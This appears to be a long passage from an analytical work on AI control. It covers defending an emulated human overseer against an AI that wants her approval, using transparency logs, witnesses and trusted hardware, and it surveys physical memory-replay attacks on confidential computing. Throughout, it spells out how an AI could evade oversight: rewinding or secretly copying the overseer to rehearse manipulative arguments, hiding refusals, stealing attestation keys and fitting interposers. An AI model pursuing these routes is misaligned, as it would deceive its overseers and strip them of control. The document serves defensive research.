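No source describes a log of an overseer's sessions. The following illustrative design combines the methods of Certificate Transparency with the protected program from the counter systems. For simplicity, it assumes that the engineer runs only during sessions and that her program saves her after each one.

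1. **Opening.** The program starts and picks a random one-time number. It hashes the AI's request and adds an entry with both to the log. The entry's position in the log becomes the session number.
2. **Witnesses.** At least seven witnesses sign a checkpoint that includes the opening. Each also sends a fresh random value. The program continues only if the checkpoint covers the entry with its own one-time number.
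3. **State.** The program loads the engineer's latest state without running it and logs a hash of that state together with the random values.
4. **Session.** The program runs her and hashes every message that she receives or sends.
5. **Verdict.** The program saves her new state. It signs the session number, the random values, the verdict, and the hashes of the request, the messages and the new state. It adds all this to the log, and the witnesses sign again.

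Like the water company's random challenge, the random values show that her verdict is new. Witnesses today return only a timed signature, so they would need an extra function to supply these values.

The log for the pump plan might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 81 | Opening: pump plan |
| 82 | State: engineer as of Friday evening |
| 83 | Verdict: refused, with a hash of her new state |
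| 84 | Opening: reworded pump plan |
| 85 | State: the one saved at entry 83 |
| 86 | Opening: pump plan, third version |
| 87 | State: the one saved at entry 83 |
| 88 | Verdict: approved, with a hash of her new state |

Before touching the pumps, the company reads the entries since the last plan it dealt with. It checks that each session started from the latest saved state and that every opening has a verdict. Session 84 has no verdict, so the company counts it as a refusal. It now knows of two refusals before the approval. With the error rates assumed earlier, the plan has a 48 percent chance of being good, compared with 99 percent if the company had seen only the approval.

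The company also has to know that these sessions concerned the same plan. It can't tell this from the hashes alone, because a reworded request has a completely different hash. The AI would have to reveal the text behind entries 81 and 84, and the company could check the text against the hashes. If the AI claimed to have lost a text, the company would also count that session as a refusal of the pump plan.

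Saving her whole state each time would take longer than the session, but the delay is acceptable when a plan gives away control of a city's water. For less serious requests, the program could save her state daily and log only the messages.

### Deleted entries

Suppose the AI runs the log and removes entries 81 to 83. The root changes, and the witnesses won't sign the new checkpoint because the AI can't produce a valid consistency proof. If the AI withholds only the verdict at entry 83, the session remains open and still counts as a refusal.

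An easier trick is to show the company an old checkpoint from before the refusal. Its signatures are valid, as the old snapshot's was, so checking them does not reveal that it is out of date. The company therefore needs to ask the witnesses directly how long the log is now. The witness protocol already lets a caller find out the size of the last checkpoint a witness signed, although its designers expect most callers to be logs. Parts of the protocol are unfinished, including how monitors should get the latest view.

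The AI could also start a new log, and a witness that has never seen that log would accept the log's first checkpoint without a consistency proof. The company must therefore insist on one particular log for the engineer, just as it must insist on one particular counter.

### Interrupted sessions

If unclosed sessions were ignored, the AI could stop the engineer whenever her questions became hostile. After a hundred sessions, the record would show 99 apparent accidents and one approval. Counting every unclosed session as a refusal removes this advantage, because stopping her is then no better for the AI than letting her refuse.

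The rule is unfair to an honest AI whose hardware fails, but if faults are rare, it will harm few good plans. When it does harm one, the company could repeat the review under its own supervision.

The one-time number prevents the AI from reusing one session for many runs. Without it, the AI could open a session, keep the witnesses' reply, and rewind the engineer repeatedly. Each run would use the same session number, and the AI would log only the verdict it liked. Because a restarted program picks a new one-time number, the old reply doesn't match, and the program has to open another session, which the witnesses then sign. This works only if the AI can't restore the program's protected memory. It also does nothing about a copy of the engineer that runs outside the protected program and never enters the log.

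### Dishonest and forgetful witnesses

The figure of four dishonest witnesses assumes that the witnesses are independent. Suppose that the AI has a 5 percent chance of corrupting any one witness. If the witnesses are independent, it corrupts at least four out of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If all ten run the same software and share a single flaw that lets the AI corrupt them all, the chance is 5 percent. Sigsum's three witnesses with one parent company raise the same concern on a smaller scale, because a court order or a dishonest executive could affect all three.

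The AI may not need to corrupt a witness if it can erase the witness's memory. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* warns that its ready-made witness stores its records only in working memory. After a restart, the witness treats every log as new and would sign an old checkpoint. The AI could wait for four such witnesses to restart, or crash them, and then present a history that omits the refusal.

Even a witness that saves its notes properly can roll itself back because of a programming error. The witness protocol gives an example in which two requests arrive at almost the same time. The witness checks both, saves and signs the longer log, then overwrites its notes with the shorter one. To prevent this, the witness must check and save in one indivisible step. An overseer's witnesses might also need their own monotonic counters, in case somebody restores their disks from a backup.

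### Loss of the network

If the AI cuts the engineer off from the witnesses, her program won't start a serious session, and the company has to fall back on its emergency rules. A separate line from the company's building to her hardware would make it harder to cut her off, as long as the AI didn't manage the equipment at both ends.

Connections and logs also fail without an attacker. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes 30 minutes in August 2026 when a Certificate Transparency log rejected most new submissions. Unusually heavy traffic had exposed a badly tuned database and a software bug. The log kept every entry it had accepted, but some submissions took up to 80 seconds. A similar failure in the engineer's log would leave the water company without an overseer for half an hour.

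Certificate authorities can send a certificate to another log if one fails. Switching logs would need tighter limits for the engineer's record, because the AI could use the switch to omit old refusals. The new log would have to begin with the last checkpoint of the old one, and the company would have to approve the change.

Ordinary delays matter less. If the witnesses took three seconds to answer at the start of a session and three at the end, the fast engineer's seven-second sessions would each take 13 seconds.

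### False messages

The AI might tell the engineer that the plan includes a manual override when it doesn't. The log can't reveal the lie, because it records whatever she was shown, true or not. The log does make it harder for the AI to show her a harmless plan and then attach her signature to a dangerous one, because the company can hash the plan it is about to carry out and compare it with the opening entry.

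If the company reads her messages before acting, it can also find the false claim about the override. For the most important facts, such as the current state of the pumps, it could send her its own signed measurements with the session's random values. The AI couldn't alter the measurements or replace them with last week's.

The witnesses also give her a better clock. Their signatures include the time, and her program can check that they are recent because they cover its new one-time number. If the AI delays the signatures, her clock may be behind. But the AI can't make a Wednesday session look like Monday morning unless it corrupts the witnesses. She would also see the session number and could ask what happened in the earlier sessions.

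### What outsiders can learn from the record

A public record of the engineer's sessions doesn't need to contain her thoughts, because it could hold hashes of her brain states instead. Sigsum's logs already use signed hashes in place of files. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a brain state from its hash.

A hash hides a short message less well than a long one. If an entry contained only the hash of "approved" or "refused", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The program should add a long random number, called a salt, to each message before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess the salt too. The company could receive the salts for the requests and verdicts, while the engineer's representative kept those for her mind states. If the company later suspected tampering, the representative could reveal one state to an investigator without exposing the rest.

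Outsiders could still see from the pattern of entries how often she worked, how long each session lasted and how many sessions had no verdict. A rival might guess from three long sessions in one night that the company was considering something difficult. The program could hide some of this by adding dummy entries or publishing in batches, but batches would slow the checks.

The problem is harder when several clients share one overseer. The water company needs to know whether the AI has tried the pump plan under another client's name, but a bank that shares the overseer won't want the company to read its requests. The clients could appoint an auditor who reads everything and reports only how many earlier sessions involved a similar plan. The auditor would have to understand the plans and be as hard to deceive as the witnesses.

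### Checking before acting

Certificate Transparency lets browsers continue without delay and check some of the evidence afterwards. Laurie and colleagues chose this because a slow or broken connection would otherwise hold up every visit. This is reasonable for websites, because an owner who finds a false certificate can have it revoked, although attackers may already have stolen some users' passwords.

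The log protects the city only if the company, or the pump controllers themselves, check it before acting on the pump plan. Once the AI has the pumps, an auditor may find 99 refusals in the log and have no way to take the pumps back. An AI that expects the plan to succeed also has little reason to worry about what a later audit finds.

Software could do most of this checking in well under a second. It can verify the signatures, look for gaps and count refusals without understanding the plan. A controller that accepted only approvals with a complete record would also be less likely to skip these checks than an employee who is told that a water main has burst.

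Someone still has to decide whether a plan that was refused earlier has really improved. That may take a person an hour, during which the fast engineer could hold about 500 sessions. With the error rates assumed earlier, she would refuse one good plan in ten the first time, and each of those would need this extra review.

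## Physical attacks that replay a computer's memory

The counters and logs described so far check the engineer's state when her program loads it from storage. While she runs, her state is in the computer's working memory, and both defences fail if the AI can put old contents back there. Since 2024, researchers with brief physical access to servers with Intel and AMD processors have done this, in several cases with equipment that cost less than $200. They have also stolen the keys used to prove which program a machine is running.

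### Encrypted memory can still be out of date

A server's working memory is usually on separate modules that plug into the circuit board, so anyone who opens the case can reach the connection between memory and processor. Trusted execution environments therefore encrypt data before it leaves the processor. Someone who copies the encrypted data can't read it, but if they later put the copy back at the same address, the processor may decrypt it without error and get an old value. The nine o'clock snapshot had the same problem, since its signature was valid even though it was old.

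Early versions of Intel's SGX could detect old data because the processor maintained a tree of counters:

1. Every block of memory had a counter that went up whenever the processor wrote to the block. The processor calculated a short tag from the block, its counter and a secret key.
2. The counters were in ordinary memory too, so an attacker could have restored a block together with its counter and tag. A second layer of counters therefore protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on.
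3. The top of the tree, the root, stayed inside the processor, where the attacker couldn't replace it.

An attacker could restore everything below the root, but the old counters would no longer match it.

As memory grows, the tree's counters take up more space, and the processor may have to check more layers when it reads a block. If blocks have 64 bytes and each counter protects eight counters in the layer below, 128 megabytes of memory needs seven layers above the blocks' own counters to reach the root, and 100 gigabytes needs eleven. *Rogue Memory*, a research team's account of the 2024 attack BadRAM, explains that the early design could protect only a limited amount of memory, so the industry moved to weaker encryption that works at larger scale. The early design couldn't handle an emulation that needs 50 to 150 gigabytes per processor.

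Early SGX varied the encryption with every write. The newer encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a root cause of two of the 2025 attacks and adds that fixing it requires changes to the processor.

| Product | What it protects | Detects old data in memory |
|---|---|---|
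| Early Intel SGX (discontinued on desktops) | Single programs, little memory | Yes |
| Intel Scalable SGX | Single programs on servers | No |
| Intel TDX | Whole virtual machines | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Whole virtual machines | No |

Arm has announced a comparable product called CCA, but the BadRAM team couldn't test it because no hardware was available.

Even early SGX didn't hide which memory addresses a program used. In 2019, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* showed that an attacker could see them by monitoring the memory bus. According to *Rogue Memory*, the equipment cost about $170,000.

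### Attacks that alter or restore data

When a server starts, each memory module reports its size to the processor. The BadRAM attack made modules report more memory than they had, so that two addresses, called aliases, led to the same physical location. An attacker who controlled the server's software could use the second address to bypass the processor's access checks, copy encrypted data and put old versions back.

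On AMD SEV-SNP, this was enough to forge attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected virtual machines. The equipment cost about $10. The attacker normally needs to handle the memory module once, but *Rogue Memory* notes that some manufacturers don't lock the chip that stores the module's size. Software with administrator rights could then change the stored size, and an AI that runs the server would already have those rights.

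The team couldn't use BadRAM against Intel TDX or Scalable SGX, which both search for aliases when the server starts and mark protected data. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), Intel's description of the design, explains that one spare bit per block records whether the last write came through the protected route. If a protected program reads a block that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack.

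In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham got around Intel's defences on older servers with an attack called Battering RAM. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module, where it could create aliases after the start-up check had finished. KU Leuven says the board costs under 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that the attack gave the researchers full access to read and write SGX-protected memory.

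*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, disclosed in September 2026, that doesn't need aliases. An interposer stops selected writes from reaching memory, so the old data stays in place and the processor later reads it as if it were new. The parts cost $159. Somebody has to visit the server once to install the device, and the attacker does everything else through software. Intel's protection bit probably doesn't help if the old data also came through the protected route, because the bit is then still correct.

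On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes to keep old contents in the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. A virtual machine under the attacker's control could then reach any address on the server. They demonstrated two consequences:

- They could switch another virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, and read its memory.
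- They could give their own virtual machine the recorded fingerprint of a legitimate one, so that it passed remote attestation with a backdoor inside.

A stronger integrity setting in TDX blocks the first but not the second. DDRop also affects Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, although SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

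### Attacks that read data and steal keys

Anyone who steals the key that signs a machine's attestation reports can sign a report that names any program, whatever the machine is really running.

WireTap, a 2025 attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record encrypted data on its way to memory, but does not replay old data. The same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so the researchers could build a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the original ones, provided the data had few possible values. Intel acknowledges that an attacker can use the method to target SGX attestation keys.

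WireTap and Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended WireTap to the newer DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* (2026) connects the attack to the industry's move from enclaves on PC hardware to virtual machines on servers. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracted the key that certifies a TDX machine's attestation keys. It also got past a feature that AMD had added to hide encrypted data from attackers.

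*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's core. According to the same report, the attack undermines Nvidia's Confidential Compute, which extends secure-enclave protection to graphics processors.

| Attack | Equipment | Main result | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Altered memory module, about $10 | Replayed and changed data, forged attestation | AMD SEV-SNP, early SGX in part |
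| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, under 50 euros | Read and changed data | Scalable SGX, AMD SEV |
| WireTap (2025) | Listening interposer | Read data, exposed attestation keys | Scalable SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Listening interposer, second-hand laboratory equipment | Read data, took attestation keys | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Compute |
| DDRop (2026) | Active interposer, $159 in parts | Made old data pass as current, forged attestation | Intel TDX, Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

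### The manufacturers' response

AMD fixed BadRAM with new firmware that checks the memory modules when the server starts, and its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the attack as medium severity. AMD does not plan to fix the interposer attacks. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. For the same reason, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* offers no mitigation for an aliasing attack that requires access to the motherboard.

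Intel takes the same view. It says it stated this limit in 2021 and that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It therefore didn't list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It suggests an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as extra protection against aliases, but DDRop can forge attestation even with cryptographic integrity on. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix it.

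Intel can fairly say that it disclosed the limit before anyone exploited it. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which houses the machines. I think the practical question for an overseer is narrower than which side is right.

Both sides agree that these products don't protect a program from whoever holds the machine, so they are suitable only if the attacker doesn't hold it.

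### An AI that can send a technician

Most of these attacks need control of the server's software, which the AI already has, and one short period of physical access. If the AI also runs the data centre, it could get that access by directing a maintenance robot, ordering altered memory modules from a supplier, or issuing a work order for a "diagnostic adaptor", which a technician could fit without knowing what it does. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and tampering during delivery among the realistic routes.

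A stolen attestation key would help the AI most when hardware fails. Suppose the water company releases the engineer's decryption and signing keys only to machines that prove they run her program. When one fails, the AI installs a replacement with altered software and signs the proof with the stolen key. The company then sends the engineer's keys, and the AI can read her mind, edit it and sign an approval in her name.

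An AI that can replay memory could rewind the overseer without her stored counters detecting it. Suppose the AI copies her encrypted working memory just after a session opens. When she is about to refuse, it pauses her program and restores the copy. The program hasn't restarted, so it doesn't check the counter or pick a new one-time number. The log's opening entry fixes the text of the plan, but the AI can try different arguments for it. A hundred runs would again give a bad plan a 63 percent chance of approval, but the log would show only one session.

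No source describes this attack on an emulation. It would be much harder than published demonstrations such as DDRop, which changed a few tables, because the AI would have to return every processor to the same instant. The memory of data-centre graphics processors is also usually inside the processor's package, where an interposer in a memory slot can't reach it.

The program that checks the counter is an easier target, because it would probably run on an ordinary server processor. Suppose the counter is at 42 and the AI loads Monday's snapshot, numbered 41. The program reads the counter and writes its value, 42, to memory. If an interposer drops that write, and the memory location still holds 41 from an earlier check, the program may accept the old snapshot. The attack would require precise timing, and the processor would have to fetch the number from memory instead of its cache, but the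 AI would need to tamper with only one machine instead of 20,000.

### Hardware that reacts to tampering

A hardware security module is a sealed device that holds secret keys and can erase them if its sensors detect an intrusion. If the engineer's signing key were stored in one, an interposer on the server's memory couldn't expose it.

Similar protection is coming to some larger chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a sensor layer on the back of the chip that monitors for physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if it detects tampering. AMD plans samples for the second half of 2027 and cautions that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. These are reconfigurable chips for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, not the processors that would run a human emulation.

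But if the AI rewinds the engineer's working memory until she approves, her program sends the module a genuine approval to sign. The AI could also set off the sensors on purpose, just as it could use up a limit on refusals. If the module held the only key to her snapshots, a false alarm would destroy her, so the company would need to keep a second copy of the key elsewhere.

### Counters and keys in another building

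The water company could keep the signing key and the session counter in its own building. The AI then couldn't reset the counter or reach the key with an interposer. But a counter that goes up only between sessions still wouldn't detect a rewind within a session.

The company's device could detect some of these replays by counting messages. Every message to the engineer would pass through the device and get a number, and her program would have to report the last number it received before getting the next message. If the AI restored her memory to its state at message 12 after she had received message 40, her program would report 12, and the device would end the session and record a refusal. No source proposes this, but it applies a monotonic counter to working memory. The AI could still rewind her between two messages, and if her emulation is exactly reproducible, she would then reach the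 same conclusion again.

This works only against an attacker who can restore old memory but not change it. Battering RAM gave its developers write access on some processors. An AI with that access could restore the engineer's old memories and insert the current message number. An altered program with a forged attestation could report whatever number the device expected.

### Guarded sites under separate control

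An attacker needs physical access to a machine to use an interposer. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to these attacks, and proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide assurance that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine, which its owner can show by identifying the machine's certificates.

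The water company could keep a list of approved machines and reject attestations from all others. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. But the list would be long, and if each of 20,000 machines had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying an interposer, the chance that at least one did would be 18 percent. Giving each machine a separate key for its own share of the engineer's brain would limit the damage from a compromised machine.

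Guards also can't stop attacks that need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that redirects the security processor's reads and writes during start-up, so the checks succeed while important protections stay off. A malicious operator can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes another software attack, which extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

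An attacker can also target the connection to the guarded site. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's proof while diverting the user's data to a compromised one. The water company might check the engineer's real machine and then talk to an altered copy of her.

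Separate control therefore has to cover the software and the network as well as physical access to the machines. If the company or a trusted provider ran the engineer's machines, and the AI could only send her requests, the AI would have to break in before it could load a snapshot or restore memory. This would remove more of the risk than any other measure, but it requires an organisation that can run thousands of processors without the AI's help. A provider that let the same AI assign its technicians or install its updates would return much of that control to the AI.

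## Rehearsing on an unrecorded copy of the overseer

A counter or a log covers only the sessions that go through it. Suppose the AI secretly copies the engineer's saved state on Sunday and runs the copy. It shows the copy hundreds of versions of the pump plan, rewinding her after each refusal, until she approves one. On Monday it presents that version to the engineer whose sessions are recorded, and she approves it too. The counter goes up by one, and the log accurately records one opening and one approval. From these records, the water company concludes that the plan is 99 percent likely to be good.

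Clients can detect a fork by comparing their histories if two copies have given them inconsistent answers. The rehearsal copy answers only the AI, so nobody outside has any of its answers to compare. The witnesses have nothing to object to either, because nobody has rewritten the log.

If running the engineer takes 20,000 graphics processors, running her copy takes just as many, and a second installation of that size would be hard to hide. But the AI could run the copy on her own machines while she is paused between sessions. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines a future in which most emulations are temporary copies that exist for one short task, so a stray copy would attract even less attention there.

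No source describes this attack on an overseer. The closest match is Shulman's proposal, quoted in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, to test an emulation's loyalties on copies of it. The AI would use the same method to find out which arguments work on the overseer.

### What carries over to the recorded session

If the emulation is deterministic and the AI controls all of its inputs, an attempt that succeeds in rehearsal is certain to succeed again. At a 1 percent success rate, the AI needs about 100 rehearsals to find an attempt that works, or 12 minutes for the fast engineer.

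The company could respond by making her less predictable. At the start of each recorded session, it would send her program a fresh random number, which the program would use to generate the noise in her simulated neurons. The rehearsals would have run with different noise, so a version that passed once in rehearsal might just have been lucky. Its chance of passing in the recorded session would be only its underlying success rate.

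This seems to conflict with the earlier idea of giving her a fixed answer to each request. The company can do both by calculating the number from the request and a secret key. Without the key, the AI can't reproduce the noise for its copy.

If the AI learned the number, it could pause the recorded session, try different arguments on a copy of the overseer with the same noise, and then resume with the argument that worked. The company would therefore have to encrypt the number so that only the engineer's protected program could read it.

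### The best of 10,000 requests

Suppose the AI has 10,000 versions of a bad plan, and their success rates follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution, with an average of 1 percent. The chance that one version's rate is below x is 1 - (1 - x)^99, so the chance that all 10,000 are below x is

(1 - (1 - x)^99)^10,000

This equals one half when x is about 9.2 percent. An AI that knew every rate could therefore typically find a version that succeeds about 9 percent of the time. That is nine times the average, but far below the certainty it would have with a deterministic engineer. If the engineer approves a good plan 90 percent of the time, an approval in her first recorded session would still make the plan about 91 percent likely to be good.

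The AI doesn't know the rates, though, and has to estimate them by running the copy:

| Method | Rehearsals | Time at 1,000 times human speed | Success rate of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try each version once and pick one that passed | 10,000 | 20 hours | 2% |
| Try the 100 or so that passed another 100 times each and pick the best | 20,000 | 40 hours | 5–6% |
| Try all 10,000 versions 100 times each and pick the best | 1 million | 83 days | 7% |

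In the last row, the winning version typically passes 13 of its 100 rehearsals. Some of those passes are luck, so its true pass rate is below 13 percent.

These results depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. Under Beta(1, 99), a version that fools her more than half the time is practically impossible, but real people have blind spots. Suppose one version in 1,000 exploits a mistake that she makes nine times out of ten. Of 10,000 versions, about ten would exploit it, and nine of those would pass the first rehearsal, along with about 100 others that passed by luck. If the AI tried all of these once more, about ten would pass again, and eight of the ten would exploit the blind spot. Picking one of the ten at random would give the AI a more than 70 percent chance of fooling her in the recorded session.

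Fresh randomness protects her against lucky versions but not against mistakes she makes consistently. The fingerprint examiners also made some of their mistakes consistently. The company could add more noise to her brain, but enough noise would also make her worse at recognising good plans.

### Stopping the copy from running

A better defence is to prevent unrecorded rehearsals. The engineer's program could encrypt every saved state with a key that never leaves the hardware counting her sessions. The AI could still copy a saved state, but it could run the copy only on that hardware, which would count each rehearsal.

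This fails if the AI steals the key, as researchers have stolen other keys from protected processors. A single theft could do lasting damage, because replacing the key wouldn't take back a mind that had already been copied. Even a copy six months out of date would probably still share most of the engineer's blind spots.

The company also has to account for every earlier version of her, including the original brain scan, the versions that developers worked on and the copies they tested, because any of these could be used for a rehearsal. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open emulation technology would be safer if the computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they can't. If the emulation software is public, anyone who obtains the engineer's scan and enough processors can run her, so the scan needs as much protection as her current state.

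Alternatively, outside parties could hold the key. The water company, a regulator and the engineer's representative might each keep a share of it, and any two shares would be enough to start her. They would release their shares only after an opening appeared in the log, and her program would switch to a new key after every session. The AI could not start a rehearsal without asking at least two of them. But the key would still have to be in the machine while she ran, so an attacker who could read the machine's memory then could take it.

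### Running her while she stays encrypted

With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without the decryption key, and the results are encrypted too. In principle, the AI could then run a copy of the engineer any number of times without being able to read anything she said. The company would hold the key and decrypt only her messages in the recorded session.

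This method is currently too slow to be practical. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, used it to run Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on a graphics processor. The model took just under 100 seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word), even though their system is dozens of times faster than two earlier ones when all three run on ordinary processors. They encrypted only the user's data and left the model readable. The engineer's mind has to be secret, so every connection in her brain would have to be encrypted too, which requires slower operations.

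Simulating a brain also takes a very long sequence of steps. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, so the computer regularly has to refresh them, which is slow. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so each layer takes about three seconds. If each step of the engineer's simulation took as long, a two-hour session with 72 million steps would take seven years. At a hundredth of a second per step, it would take eight days. The comparison is crude, because a step may be simpler than a layer. But checking whether a neuron's voltage has crossed its firing threshold could slow each step down, because the encryption scheme has no direct way to compare two numbers.

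The engineer would need thousands of graphics processors, but adding processors doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran slower on eight than on four because the connections between them couldn't carry data fast enough.

### Programs that run only once

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), describe a program that its user can run only once, on an input of their choice. Software alone can't enforce this limit, because anyone can copy it and run the copy. They therefore add a simple memory device that holds two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. When the user asks for one key, the device changes a tamper-proof bit, hands over that key and never releases the other.

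To turn an ordinary program into a one-time program, its maker does the following:

1. Rewrite the program as a circuit of simple logical operations on bits.
2. Encrypt the circuit so that it runs only with one key for each bit of the input. Each bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
3. Put each pair of keys in its own memory device.

The user chooses an input and takes the matching key for each bit from a separate device, which then won't release its other key. A second input would differ in at least one bit, so the user couldn't get all the keys for it. Goldwasser and colleagues also had to stop a malicious user from choosing the later bits after learning something from the earlier ones. Their devices therefore hide the random bits that mask the result until the user has fixed the whole input.

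If the company could compile the engineer into such a program, the AI would have one attempt and no rehearsals. A request of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 devices, which is manageable, but the circuit would be too large because its size grows with the program's running time. If the engineer has one petabyte of memory and each simulation step adds only one byte of circuit per byte of memory, a two-hour session would need a circuit of 72 million petabytes. She would also have to judge a complete written case, since the AI couldn't answer her questions after choosing its input.

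A shielded processor that counts its own runs would avoid the enormous circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such processors too complex and expensive, and worried that they would leak their keys. Processors have since changed, and Zhao, Choi and colleagues built one-time programs with the trusted execution environments of existing chips (*One-Time Programs made Practical*, 2019). The engineer would still be relying on the counted hardware, with the same exposure to physical attacks. A 2022 blog post, also titled *One-Time Programs* like the original paper, says of the simpler memory devices that "the hardware required by scientists does not actually exist".

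Quantum physics may eventually offer an alternative. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines quantum states with hardware that keeps no record of past use, so an attacker would gain nothing by resetting it. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) studies programs whose user chooses the input but not the randomness, the same restriction the company wants on the engineer's neural noise. The experiments are still tiny. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) describes a noisy demonstration with operations on single bits.

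### A last check by people

The AI can't copy or rewind anyone on the water company's staff. If it rehearsed the pump plan on the engineer and then came back with a different version, the engineer would remember the first one.

Sending serious plans to a person slows those decisions down. Suppose the engineer works without a break at a thousand times human speed and reviews a plan about every seven seconds. If one plan in 100 is serious enough to go to a person, a serious plan would arrive about every 12 minutes. Five people on duty at all hours could keep up if each review took an hour. The company would probably accept an hour's delay before handing over control of its pumps, but this wouldn't work for a decision that had to be made within a minute.

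The check is also weaker if the people doing it share the engineer's blind spots. An argument the AI has refined over 10,000 rehearsals on her may well persuade somebody with the same training. The company should choose people with different backgrounds and have them read the plan before they see the AI's case for it.

### Predicting her without a copy

All these technical defences rely on the AI needing the engineer's brain state to rehearse. It might instead use her past sessions to build a model of how she judges plans, then rehearse on the model.

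The best evidence on this comes from "digital twins", language models that use information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier study in which twins based on two-hour interviews reached a relative accuracy of 85 percent on a survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026).

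Peng and colleagues then tested how much of such accuracy is specific to the individual. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared people's answers with those of their digital twins. Each twin had its person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a near miss earned partial credit.

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
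|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| None | 73.4% |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 62.9% |

The personal data added little to the model's general information about people. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in four other datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. The models mostly predicted the average answer to each question and missed most of how each person's answer differed from it, even with richer descriptions or extra training on human answers. Newer models may not solve this. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that newer models improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed.

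*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) probably reports the test most like predicting an overseer's decision. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the adults then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0 percent of their answers with the full interview and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7 percent. In 85 percent of the errors examined, a second model found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice. The sample was small, so the interview could still improve accuracy by up to about three percentage points.

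These results may understate what an AI could learn about the engineer. Su and colleagues had an hour of general conversation, while the AI might have years of her verdicts on similar plans, with her reasons. This kind of evidence seems more useful. In *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026), 80 people made simulated investments, and a model predicted what each would do the next day. Leaving out a person's recent trades made the model much worse at predicting whether they would trade at all, while leaving out other information made relatively little difference. Even so, the simulations were much better at resembling the investors broadly than at matching their individual decisions.

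The AI may not need to predict her as an individual, either. It could use a model of how engineers usually think to find a plan that most of them would wrongly approve. The twins' weakness protects her against attacks tailored to her own quirks, but not against attacks that exploit mistakes common among engineers.

On the other hand, the AI has to predict a rare mistake, which is harder than predicting a typical answer. Suppose its model picks out half of the versions she would wrongly approve, but also 5 percent of those she would refuse. If she approves 1 percent of all versions, a version the model picks has only a 9 percent chance of approval. That matches the best of 10,000 requests, without any rehearsal on a copy. These error rates are invented, and no study seems to have measured how well a model predicts a verdict that someone reaches after two hours of questions about a technical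 plan. The twin studies use short questions, so they don't show whether an AI could do this.

The company could make the engineer harder to predict by encrypting her reports so that the AI learns only whether she approved. But an honest AI would then find it harder to fix a plan she had refused for a good reason. And if she can question the AI about its plans, it will still learn something about her from her questions.
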